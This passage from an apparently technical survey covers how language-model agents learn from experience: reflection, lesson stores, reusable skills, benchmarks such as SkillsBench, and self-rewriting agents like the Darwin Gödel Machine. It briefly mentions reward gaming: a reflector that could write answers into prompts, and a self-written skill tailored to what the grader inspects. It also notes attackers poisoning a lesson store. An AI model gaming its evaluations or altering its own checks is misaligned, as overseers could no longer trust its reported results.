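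ACE's long lists are hard to reconcile with the argument in *Experience Compression Spectrum* that more condensed experience transfers better. Zhang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a model does best with long, detailed advice and can pick out what is relevant itself. The disagreement may come mostly from differences between tasks. AppWorld has many applications, each with its own quirks that a summary would lose. Zhang and colleagues concede that models often do better on HotpotQA with brief instructions, and that the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule.

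### Training a model to write the lessons

In the methods so far, a general-purpose model writes the lessons without being trained to do so. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether training helps. It uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One copy, the actor, stays frozen and attempts tasks. The other, the reflector, reads the actor's current system prompt and its latest three or five trajectories, then writes a new system prompt for different tasks of the same type. The actor attempts each new batch only once before the next rewrite.

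Shalev and colleagues trained the reflector with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The reflector writes eight candidate prompts, and the actor replays the batch of $k$ tasks under each of them. A prompt $p$ earns the average result,

$$\mathcal{R}(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} R(\text{actor}, e_j, p)$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the tasks whose trajectories the reflector has just read. This reward has an obvious weakness, because a reflector could raise it by writing the answers to those particular tasks into the prompt. Shalev and colleagues therefore instructed the reflector to write for future tasks, and they tested it on types of task that had never come up in training. In ALFWorld, for example, it trained on tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, and faced tasks that involved cooling one.

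The table gives the actor's success rates on the new task types, with five trajectories per batch. MiniHack is a set of small grid-world games.

| Task type | Starting prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 13.3% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld: pick two | 27.7% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
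| MiniHack: put on | 24.8% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The scores for both reflectors are somewhat inflated, because Shalev and colleagues picked the best of the ten prompts from each run and reported its score on the same tasks they had used to pick it. This exaggerates the gain over the starting prompt, but it shouldn't favour the trained reflector much over the untrained one. With three trajectories per batch, the trained reflector also did better on every task type except "zap", where it scored 14.1% against the untrained reflector's 18.8%.

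How far the ability transfers is less clear. Reflectors trained only on MiniHack also wrote prompts for ALFWorld. The one with five trajectories per batch beat the untrained model on four of six task types, but the one with three did worse on all six. The experiment shows that structural learning (changing the reflector's weights) can improve verbal learning (the prompts it writes for the actor), at least for a small model in simple environments.

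### Lessons from bad feedback

An agent that misjudges an attempt will draw the wrong lesson from it. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited in Rodionov's *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), found that models can become less accurate when they try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Tayal and colleagues report in their survey that the problem is worse in smaller models and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. They attribute the failures to blind spots that affect both the answer and the check. If a model got an answer wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it still lacks it when it checks the answer.

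Reflexion itself provides an early example. On the 50 Rust problems, reflection without tests lowered GPT-4's score from 60% to 52%. The agent could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and broke some that worked. Tests that the model writes for itself only partly solve this problem. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Reflexion scored 77.1% against 80.1% for plain GPT-4. Of the programs that passed all the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, and the agent submitted them without revising them. On HumanEval, where Reflexion did well, that figure was 1.4%.

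ACE shows the same dependence. In one test, the agent labeled figures in financial reports with one of 139 types and added to its list of lessons as it worked. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it saw the correct label after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. In a second financial test, which required calculating with formulas, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the correct answers. The agent may notice mistakes more easily in calculations than in labels.

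Self-judgement can sometimes help. When Allard and colleagues withheld the outcomes on Gaia2, the agent judged its own attempts correctly 70% of the time, and its success rate rose from 48.3% to 51.2% with the lessons it wrote. This gain is less than half of what it achieved with true outcomes, and is small enough that it may be partly luck.

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can receive a correct error message and still misidentify the cause. Once a mistaken lesson is in the text store, the agent may repeat the mistake in every later session. An attacker who gets text into the store can exploit the same persistence.

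### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson that was right when the agent wrote it can also become wrong as conditions change. If the agent keeps every lesson, the outdated ones mislead it, but if it deletes those, it has to relearn them when the old conditions return. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the retention-forgetting dilemma in *Closing the Feedback Loop*.

They studied it in stock forecasting, where conditions change often and the market eventually reveals who was right. Their agent looked at a chart of 20 days of prices for one of five large technology companies and predicted the direction over the next five days. It learned rules from the years 2013 to 2016 and then made predictions for 2017. Cui and colleagues compared four ways of handling those rules:

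| Handling of rules | Correct direction in 2017 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% |
| Keep every rule | 46.3% |
| Score rules and rewrite them in place | 51.1% |
| Log each rule's record and deactivate bad ones | 56.5% |

In the last version, a critic compares each forecast with the one the agent would have made without rules, to judge whether a rule helped. The success or failure of the forecast alone would not show this. The agent adds the judgement to a log for that rule. Rules with a consistently bad record are removed from the agent's context but stay in storage with their logs, so the agent can see why an earlier rule failed before it writes a similar one. The agent also writes guidance on which rules take priority and when to make no prediction.

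Keeping every rule clearly did harm in this experiment, since the agent would have done better with none. The harm of forgetting, the other half of the dilemma, is argued but not measured, because no version of the agent deleted its failed rules and then met the old conditions again. The 56.5% also comes from five stocks in a single year. Cui and colleagues ran each version five times, which measures how much the model's answers vary but not how much markets do. They acknowledge that prices mostly rose in the period, but they did not compare the agent with the simple strategy of always predicting a rise, which might have done well too.

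Still, keeping such a log seems sensible for any agent whose surroundings change. ExpeL deletes an insight when its count reaches zero and keeps no record of why. ACE counts how often an entry helped or harmed but doesn't record under what circumstances. With a log, an agent could discover that a rule about the billing tests works in one repository and fails in another.

### Advice the agent does not follow

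Even a correct and current lesson does nothing if the agent ignores it. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, when they compared how people and agents learn Four in a Row, six-by-six Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to keep a cat from reaching the edge. Each game has a particular bad habit that beginners easily fall into. In Othello it is flipping as many discs as possible, which often leaves the player with few good moves later. Guo and colleagues used solvers and search programs to rate individual moves, so they could detect learning before it led to more wins.

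The participants, who included master's and doctoral students, reported no recent experience with the games and played at least 11 games each. Moves in critical positions improved for 11 of 12 Four in a Row players and 10 of 11 Othello players, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. Guo and colleagues also recorded 128 games for each of four agent designs that learn from their own play. These agents improved for short stretches and then got worse again.

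The agents often wrote good notes, but they did not always play well. By its fiftieth game of CircleCat, an agent called CEL had written that it should seal gaps shared by several escape routes. In that game it waited until the cat was next to the edge, blocked one exit, and lost. It then extended its notes and lost the next game in nearly the same way. Its strategy text grew by 14% over the two games. In Othello, another agent correctly observed that the most important thing was to choose a move that would leave it able to keep playing. One turn later it had no legal move, and it lost by 25 discs to 11.

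Guo and colleagues describe several ways an agent can fail to turn experience into better behaviour. It may miscalculate the position a move leads to, as CEL did when it wrongly claimed that a move would win a game of Four in a Row. It may calculate correctly but misjudge which position is better. It may write down a sound principle but fail to check it before each move. Or it may blame a loss on the last few moves when the real mistake came much earlier. Writing more notes can do little about the first two failures, which are weaknesses of the model itself.

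The gap between people and agents is narrower if one looks only at wins. The median player went from winning none of the first games of Four in a Row to winning 10% of the last ones, and didn't improve in the other two games. The researchers also picked these games because beginners have a specific habit to unlearn. The study is better evidence that agents fail to apply their own advice than that people learn quickly.

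### Retrieval, context length and the frozen model

A stored lesson can help only if the agent finds it, fits it into the context and acts on it.

Finding the right lesson matters more than having many. On ALFWorld, ExpeL's success rate fell from 59% to 42.5% when it used random past successes as examples instead of similar ones. On Gaia2, randomly chosen lessons helped most when there were 40 to 60, and adding more made the agent perform worse. Choosing lessons by task similarity doesn't always find the right ones either. Allard and colleagues found that matching the text of task descriptions retrieves lessons about the same tools, such as calendar lessons for a calendar task, but not necessarily lessons about the mistake the agent is about to make. Having a large model read and rank the lessons works better, but becomes impractical as the collection grows.

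Context length limits how much the agent can read, even when the search goes well. A full record of failures soon outgrows the context window, as Kansal and colleagues found on GAIA, and condensing the record risks the kind of collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw. Reading also costs money. The 20 lessons on Gaia2 added about 20,000 tokens to a 12,000-token system prompt, and the agent had to process them again at every turn. Writing, selecting and rereading the lessons raised the total cost by 40%. The cost would have been higher without caching, which lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of repeated text. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, caching cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%.

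The hardest limit to get around is the model's ability to use what it reads. Rodionov gave agents seven tutorial mazes before a target maze. The extra experience lowered scores for agents built on GPT-5.5. For agents built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised scores at one setting of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. This suggests that verbal learning will improve to some extent as models do. The form of the lesson also matters. When Kansal and colleagues trained an agent's reflections into small add-on sets of weights, its success rate on GAIA tasks was 10.3 percentage points higher than when it read the same reflections in its context.

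Another of Rodionov's experiments shows how much can depend on whether the model has to remember to follow a rule. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent had instructions on when to reset a game but made the decision itself, and it scored well below an agent designed specifically for those games. Rodionov then told the model not to reset games and had a short script do it whenever a game ended. This closed 34% to 60% of the gap, although the agent received no new information about the games.

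## Procedural learning: skills the agent can reuse

Rodionov supplied the script that reset the games. In procedural learning, the agent itself writes such a script, or instructions for the model to follow, and saves what it wrote for later tasks.

### The life of a skill

Suppose an agent has to import a supplier's invoices into the billing program. After several false starts it notices that the supplier writes dates with the day first, converts them, and completes an import that passes every check. The trajectory now contains a useful procedure mixed with details that will never matter again. To make a skill out of it, the agent goes through something like the following steps:

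1. It picks out the part of the trajectory that worked and drops the false starts.
2. It replaces particulars with parameters. The file `acme_march.csv` becomes `file`, the day-first rule becomes `date_order`, and the result is a function, `import_invoices(file, date_order)`.
3. It tests the function, ideally on another supplier's file as well as the original one. A function that looks for a column called "Acme total" would fail here.
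4. It stores the function with a short description, such as "import a supplier's invoices, whatever the order of the dates".
5. When a later task resembles the description, the control program shows the skill to the model.
6. The model calls the function with new values. If the skill is in prose, the model follows the steps.
7. If the skill begins to fail, perhaps because the billing program now expects a different file format, the agent repairs it or removes it.

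The second step largely determines how widely the agent can use the skill. A function with "March" hard-coded won't work for April, but if every detail becomes a parameter, the model has almost as much to work out as it did the first time.

Methods differ most in the third step. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 of them. Their checks range from automated tests to evaluation by another model, and at least one method has no check.

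### Voyager

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, carried out most of this cycle in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. It used a frozen GPT-4 in three roles.

GPT-4 set the curriculum by reading a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures, then proposing a task slightly beyond what the agent had already done. An agent that had just made a wooden pickaxe might be asked to mine stone. GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, and the game ran it. If the program crashed or fell short, GPT-4 revised it using the error messages and the state of the game. In a step Wang and colleagues called self-verification, a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the agent had completed the task and, if not, criticised the attempt. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

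Voyager stored each successful program with a description and retrieved the five most relevant when it wrote a new program. New programs could call old ones, so a program for smelting iron could become one line in a program for making an iron pickaxe.

Voyager's results are now mainly of historical interest. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agent, and it reached some milestones up to 15.3 times as fast. It could also use its skill library in a newly generated world. Without self-verification, the number of items fell by 73%, an early sign that checking skills matters as much as writing them. Checking was fairly easy in Minecraft because tasks such as making a pickaxe have a clear outcome and the rules of the game never change.

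### Workflows and their upkeep

Websites change, and a program that clicks the third button on a page stops working when someone adds a button above it. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which Zora Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore stores routines, called workflows, as text. A model reads trajectories that appear to have succeeded, finds routines that could be useful again, and replaces specific details with placeholders. One workflow finds a place on a map by its name. The agent can later use it as the first part of a longer workflow that looks up the place's postcode. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of shops, forums and other websites, AWM raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.5% to 35.5%.

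Tests of AWM with newer models have been less favourable. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 27.7% on WebArena with AWM and 28.1% with no workflows. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AWM in the simulated households of ALFWorld, where it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 94.8% to 99.3% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.6% to 67.2%, a drop too large to be chance. A fixed sequence of steps may hurt a model that follows it too closely. Both teams used AWM as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason than its inventors to get the best results from it.

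AWM focuses on extracting routines, while MemP (Fang et al., 2025) puts more weight on maintaining them. MemP stores successful trajectories both as detailed steps and as shorter scripts. Fang and colleagues compared several ways of updating this collection, including adding every new memory, adding only those from successful attempts, and correcting a memory after the agent followed it and failed. Correction worked best. They also found that a weaker model could benefit from memories built by a stronger one.

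A change to a skill that fixes one failure may break a case that used to work, so Lu and colleagues test every repair. Their agent keeps its procedures as a graph, in which each link between two steps has notes on when to take it, how to proceed and what to avoid. A model compares failed attempts with successful ones and proposes links and steps to add or delete. The edited graph replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well on a separate set of validation tasks. The agent also saves rejected edits and their results so that the model doesn't keep proposing them. Across six benchmarks and four models, this method came first or tied for first in 21 of 24 comparisons with other ways of storing experience.

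When ties are accepted, edits that make no difference can enter the graph, and so can slightly harmful ones that do well on the validation tasks by chance. A stricter rule would keep these out, but it would also reject some edits that help in rare situations the validation tasks don't include.

### Choosing a skill in the middle of a task

Many agents choose their skills once, when a task begins. This works poorly on websites, where the useful skill depends on the page the agent has reached. An agent changing a delivery address needs to find the account settings and then fill in a form, which it may not know about until it gets there.

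SkillAny chooses again at every step. It also keeps its skills to a few actions each, because a whole trajectory is usually too specific to reuse and a single click is too small to be worth storing. After a second model judges a task successful, the control program slides windows of several lengths along the trajectory, each covering a few consecutive actions. A model selects the stretches that would be useful elsewhere and writes a description and a program for each.

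Each candidate then has to pass a test, which SkillAny takes from an earlier method, ASI. The control program replaces the actions in the window of the original trajectory with a call to the new skill, then reruns the full trajectory. It keeps the skill only if the second model still judges the task complete.

On later tasks, the control program gives each skill $s$ a score at each step $t$:

$$\text{score}_t(s) = \alpha \cos(g, d_s) + (1-\alpha)\cos(r_t, d_s)$$

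Here $g$, $r_t$ and $d_s$ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the task, of a summary of the current page, and of the skill's description. The cosine is high when two meanings are close, and $\alpha$ sets how much the task counts relative to the page. Overlapping windows produce many near-copies of the same skill, so the program lowers the score of any candidate that resembles one it has already picked. It then gives the model five skills, and the model can use one of them or take an ordinary action.

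With GPT-4.1, SkillAny raised success on WebArena from 28.1% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for ASI, and reduced the average number of steps from 6.0 to 4.8. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, success rose from 16.5% to 24.2%. The agent attempted the tasks in sequence and could use only skills from earlier ones, so it was not repeating tasks it had already solved. But rerunning a trajectory shows only that a skill works where it came from. The second model can also be wrong, so a failed attempt may supply a skill.

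### Learning procedures for measuring images

*Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills more thoroughly. It gives models image questions that nobody can answer just by looking. In one type of task, a program has shifted a photograph sideways and downwards, so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the model has to find the exact shift in pixels. The model gets a Python interpreter and has to write a program that computes the answer.

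GPT-5.6-luna answered 25.0% of such questions by reasoning without code and 43.0% with the interpreter. The models often chose the right algorithm but made coding mistakes that raised no error, such as being off by one pixel. They tended to repeat these mistakes on questions of the same type, so one written procedure could prevent many of them.

The model builds a separate library of skills for each of 30 task types. A library can hold at most six skills of at most 250 words each, which prevents the model from simply recording the answers to its training problems. Each skill states when it applies, lists numbered steps, and names an intermediate result to draw as a picture. It also describes how the picture looks when the program is working and when it isn't.

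The library develops as follows:

1. The model attempts 60 training problems without any skills, and the control program saves the trajectories.
2. The model reads some of its failures at each level of difficulty, together with some successes, and proposes up to three edits. It can add, replace or delete a skill.
3. The control program tries the edited library on 32 of the training problems. It remembers the best library so far, but the next round starts from the latest version even if the score has dropped.
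4. After five rounds without improvement, the model can investigate its failures directly. It gets the images, its old code and the right answers, and has up to ten steps in which to rerun the code, inspect intermediate values and try repairs. A repair has to work on at least two failed problems before the model writes it into a skill.
5. When the rounds run out, the control program tries the best library on 50 validation problems that played no part in the editing. It keeps the library only if the score is at least three percentage points higher than without skills. Otherwise the second-best library gets one chance, and if that fails too, the model goes without skills for this type of task.

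The final check therefore applies to the finished library. A harmful edit can survive it if the other skills make up for the damage.

Yang and colleagues then tested each model on 100 new problems of every type. They also gave some models skills that another model had written.

| Model solving the problems | No skills | Its own skills | Skills from Qwen3.5-27B | Skills from GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
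| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1% | 30.6% | 34.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 27.7% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32.6% | 55.9% | (its own) | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 43.0% | 66.6% | not tested | (its own) |

These gains are large, with Qwen3.5-27B going from 44% to 100% on the shifted photographs. Skills from the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna, helped the other models least, which complicates the finding from MemP. Yang and colleagues think that GPT-5.6-luna wrote procedures for a competent programmer, and that the smaller models made mistakes carrying them out.

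When Yang and colleagues removed the fourth step, rerunning the failed code, and let the model only read its failures, Qwen3.5-27B's average gain on the validation problems fell from 19.7 points to 13.8. Rerunning helped most on tasks that involve recovering a hidden transformation of the image. On tasks such as counting faint spots, reading alone did slightly better.

The final check is loose. Each of the 50 validation problems is worth two percentage points, so a library can pass by helping the model solve two more of them, and Qwen3.5-27B had three attempts at building a library for each type. One library that passed, for finding the colour of a translucent film, lowered accuracy on the new problems from 39% to 29%. The training and test problems also came from the same generator, so the results show that a model can learn a procedure for a narrow type of task, but not that it would do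 better on other types.

### Packaged skills

Most people who use skills today encounter them as folders. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a format in which each folder contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a one-line description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents, so the model can follow the instructions where a task needs judgement and run a script where it needs precision. Codex and other agents can use such folders too.

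The agent reads only the descriptions at first, and loads the instructions for a skill when it decides to use it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million published skills by April 2026, though some may appear in more than one source. Their instructions had a median length of about 1,200 tokens. An agent with 100 skills of that length would have to read 120,000 tokens to see all the instructions, but only 5,000 to see the descriptions if each takes 50 tokens. About 60% of the folders that Li and colleagues could download held only the SKILL.md file, so most packaged skills are prose that the model may or may not follow. (Downloaded skills can also be unsafe, a danger taken up later along with other threats to an agent's safety.)

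### How much skills help on SkillsBench

SkillsBench is a set of 87 tasks that come with packaged skills and a program that grades the result. The tasks include comparing the filings of investment funds, scheduling a factory and analysing earthquakes. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Each attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

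The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 percentage points for the weakest model to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Skills helped most when a task depended on a detail that the model didn't know. In one task that required pivot tables in a spreadsheet, agents without skills loaded the data correctly but built ordinary tables, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. A skill that explained the right function raised their success rate to 40.7%.

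The skills lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some recommended a method that was correct but needlessly heavy. Others replaced a better approach the model would have taken without them, or relied on a tool the agent couldn't debug. Shorter skills seemed to work better. Tasks with skills of up to medium length gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. These were different tasks, so skill length may not explain the difference.

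The average gain probably overstates how much skills would help with ordinary work, because the organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and asked contributors for tasks that skills make much easier. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also argue that the skills are too closely fitted to the tasks. For a task about finding days of flooding, the three skills supply the source of the water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. Together, these are nearly a full solution. Li and colleagues screened the skills for leaked answers, but a skill can pass such a screen and still fit one task much better than any other.

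Liu and colleagues then made the conditions gradually more realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.4% of tasks when they told it to load all the curated skills, and 51.2% when it could decide for itself which to load. When it had to search for them among 34,000 other skills, it solved 40.1%. With the curated skills removed from the collection, it solved 38.4%, only three points more than with no skills. Two weaker models did slightly worse in this last condition than without skills.

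Agents can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills they retrieve. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explore each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and rewrite the skills it retrieved to suit that task. Its success rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%, even though nobody had written skills for this benchmark.

### When models write their own skills for SkillsBench

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could do without the curated skills by writing their own.

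| Scaffold and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. In the first version of the experiment, in February 2026, the average loss was only 1.3 points. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable because both the models and the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that a later 87-task release shared only 79 tasks with an 86-task version that another study used. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, considered the first results useful evidence but called for independent replication on other benchmarks.

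In one session, the model looked at the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. In another, a fresh copy of the model attempted the task with those skills. The first copy had no attempts to learn from and no feedback on whether its advice worked. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write a useful procedure in advance, not whether it can learn one from experience.

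The result is hard to interpret even as a test of writing skills in advance. In 10 of 12 trajectories that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. They had chosen extreme cases, but if agents often left the skills unopened, bad advice can't account for most of the 11-point loss. In some Claude Code runs, the agent put so much effort into writing skills that it had little left for the task. Agents that did use their skills sometimes trusted them too much. In a task about measuring a person's pulse by radar, the model had written a script that accepted implausible results, and it had left out a cross-check that the curated skill included.

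The greatest success is no more encouraging, because the skill would have been little use for any web page except the one it was written to repair. The model had access to that page when it wrote the skill, and the skill listed the exact components that the grading program would inspect.

### Gains on tasks that don't resemble the training

The same worry applies to experiments in which agents do learn from experience. If an agent fixes ten faults in one program and then gets an eleventh, it may do well by copying its old code. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EngramBench* that many reported gains mix such copying with real learning. In their benchmark, the training and test projects need similar engineering but share no code or business rules. For example, an agent might learn how to resend a lost update in a program that distributes settings, and later need the same idea for a program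 that reports incidents.

A model condensed the records of 30 training projects into 368 skills, and then condensed those into 20. Tan and colleagues tested these on four new projects, running each three times. The agent used GPT-5.5, and another model played a client who checked on the agent's progress.

The skills raised the share of requirements met by the finished programs from 46.6% to 51.3%. The share rose by 14.8 points on a project about holding payments in escrow but fell by 1.5 points on one about reserving capacity. The effect on effort was much larger, with average coding time falling from 189 minutes to 84 and the number of tokens from 50.0 million to 40.2 million. The agent seems to have made fewer false starts, although it still struggled with the details that determine whether a program passes its tests.

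Twelve runs are too few for small differences to mean much. When Tan and colleagues removed 70% of the training records before producing the skills, the agent met 52.6% of the requirements, slightly more than with the full records. The time saving is more convincing because it appeared with both sets of skills and disappeared when they cut the 20 skills to three about basic interfaces.

The results fit the argument that earlier benchmarks overstate learning, but they don't measure by how much. Measuring that would require testing the same skills on two sets of new projects, one similar to the training projects and one not. Similar tasks aren't always a flaw in a benchmark, since a company that imports invoices from the same suppliers every month would be happy with an agent that only gets better at that task.

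### Why some self-written skills work

In the experiments that found clear gains, the model wrote its skills after attempting the tasks, and the skills were tested before the agent relied on them. Voyager checked that each program achieved its goal in the game. SkillAny reran the original task with the new skill in place, and Yang and colleagues tried each library on problems that the model had not used to write it. The agents in SkillsBench wrote skills without attempting the tasks first or testing the results, and they did worse than they did with no skills.

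The experiments in between had mixed results. AWM learns from real trajectories but doesn't rerun its workflows, and it has helped some models and hurt others. The skills in EngramBench came from long, detailed records. They saved time but didn't improve the finished programs much. Human experts checked that the skills were useful, but Tan and colleagues chose the final 20 for the range of engineering they covered rather than for how much they helped on new projects.

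Curated skills also had the advantage of being tested. Before accepting a task into SkillsBench, reviewers ran several agents on it with and without the skills. The comparison between human-written and model-written skills therefore also compared tested skills with untested ones.

This makes testing the most likely explanation, but nobody seems to have isolated its effect. Unlike AWM, SkillAny stores programs and chooses among them at every step, as well as testing them. On WebArena, CER reached 33.9% by retrieving past experiences, slightly more than ASI did with tested programs. The best direct evidence comes from removing the checks within a single system. Voyager found far fewer items without self-verification, and Qwen3.5-27B lost about a third of its gain when it could no longer rerun its failed code. A cleaner experiment would compare a full collection of skills written from experience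 with the same collection after removing those that fail a test.

### When a skill pays for itself

Testing costs money, and so does every use of a skill that turns out not to fit. Let $C$ be the cost of making and testing a skill, $s$ the saving each time it helps, $h$ the loss each time it misleads the agent, $m$ the share of uses in which it misleads, and $r$ the cost of finding and reading it. The agent recovers the original cost after

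$$N = \frac{C}{(1-m)\,s - m\,h - r}$$

uses, provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive.

The prices in this example, for the skill for importing invoices, are invented but plausible. Writing the skill costs $2. The agent tests it on 20 old imports, once with the skill and once without, which adds $20 at $0.50 a run. When the skill helps, it saves $0.20 in computation. When it misleads the agent, undoing the damage costs $1. Finding and reading the skill costs $0.02 each time.

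| Share of uses that mislead | Net saving per use | Uses needed to recover $22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.18 | 123 |
| 5% | $0.12 | 184 |
| 10% | $0.06 | 367 |
| 15% | $0.00 | never |

At these prices, a skill that works 85% of the time is worthless, because one bad use cancels the savings from five good ones. If nobody notices the mistake and the company pays the wrong invoice, the loss is far more than $1, so the acceptable failure rate is much lower.

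With the same numbers, the value of testing depends on how often the agent uses the skill and how often the untested version misleads it. Suppose the untested version would mislead the agent in 10% of uses, and testing lowers this to 5%. The untested version costs $2 and breaks even after 34 uses, long before the tested one. Testing costs $20 and saves another $0.06 per use, so it takes 334 uses to pay for itself. For a skill that the agent will need twice a year, a quick check is probably enough. But if the untested version would mislead the agent in 20% of uses, the agent would lose $0.06 per use and be better off without it.

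With the settings that Yang and colleagues used for GPT-5.6-luna, building one library takes about 420 to 470 attempts at the task if all the rounds run, plus the calls in which the model studies its failures. The model then answers about 24 more questions correctly out of every 100. Spread over a thousand questions, the attempts used to build the library come to less than half an attempt per question.

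In EngramBench, the skills saved about 9.8 million tokens per project. If each of the 30 training projects had used as many tokens as a test project without skills, the agent would have to complete about 150 more projects to save as many tokens as the training used. But if clients wanted the training projects done anyway, the only extra tokens would be those used to write the skills, and the agent might save that many within a few projects.

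The money spent making a skill doesn't matter when deciding whether to keep it. At the prices above, the agent should retire or repair the import skill when it misleads in more than 15% of recent uses, even if it has a long record of success. To apply this rule, the agent has to record the outcome of each use. It also has to recognize when the skill caused a failure, which is difficult in a long task where many other things could have gone wrong.

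## Structural learning: agents that rewrite their own program

An agent that saves a skill still runs the same program, but it can also rewrite that program. A coding agent's scaffold is an ordinary software project, usually a few folders of Python files, so the agent can edit it like any other project. For example, someone can give the agent a copy of its own code and ask it to add a tool that edits single lines. These changes affect only the code and leave the model frozen.

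The idea is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to programs such as EURISKO, which in the early 1980s modified and tested its own rules of thumb but relied on its user to discard the bad ones. The machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *Goedel Machines* doesn't need a user to do this, because it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Language models made a less strict version practical, because they can suggest edits that a programmer might plausibly make, and benchmark tests can show which ones work.

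### ADAS, Gödel Agent and SICA

In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), by Hu and colleagues, a meta agent writes the code for a new agent, a benchmark scores that agent, and the meta agent uses the result when it writes the next one. The meta agent's own code never changes, so improvements in the agents it designs don't make it better at designing them.

Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues, is a single program that works on tasks and rewrites its own code while it runs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that the tasks given to such systems don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. Getting better at arithmetic puzzles, for instance, doesn't make an agent a better programmer.

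SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues, avoids this problem because its tasks are programming tasks. It starts with basic tools for editing files, scores each version of itself on a benchmark, and builds on the best version so far. The search can stall if the best version is hard to improve.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also has a coding agent rewrite itself, but it keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. The first agent in the archive is deliberately simple. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting only whole files.

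Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in six programming languages. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It also sees the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
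3. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent.

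On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) kept the ability to edit code. The edits that produced the other 39 left them unable to modify anything, including themselves. This did little harm because each parent was still in the archive, but an agent with only one copy of its program would have lost the ability to modify itself after a few edits.

The agent cannot edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents, or the tests. The diagnosis by o1 is also fixed, although *Hyperagents* (2026) later made the procedure for proposing changes editable.

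### Choosing a parent

If the DGM always picked the agent with the highest score, it would behave much like SICA. It instead gives each agent a weight that rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solved, $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, and $p_i$ is its chance of becoming the next parent. Agents with a perfect score are left out. For an archive of three agents, the formula might give:

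| Agent | Score $\alpha$ | Working children $n$ | Score factor | Children factor | Weight $w$ | Chance $p$ |
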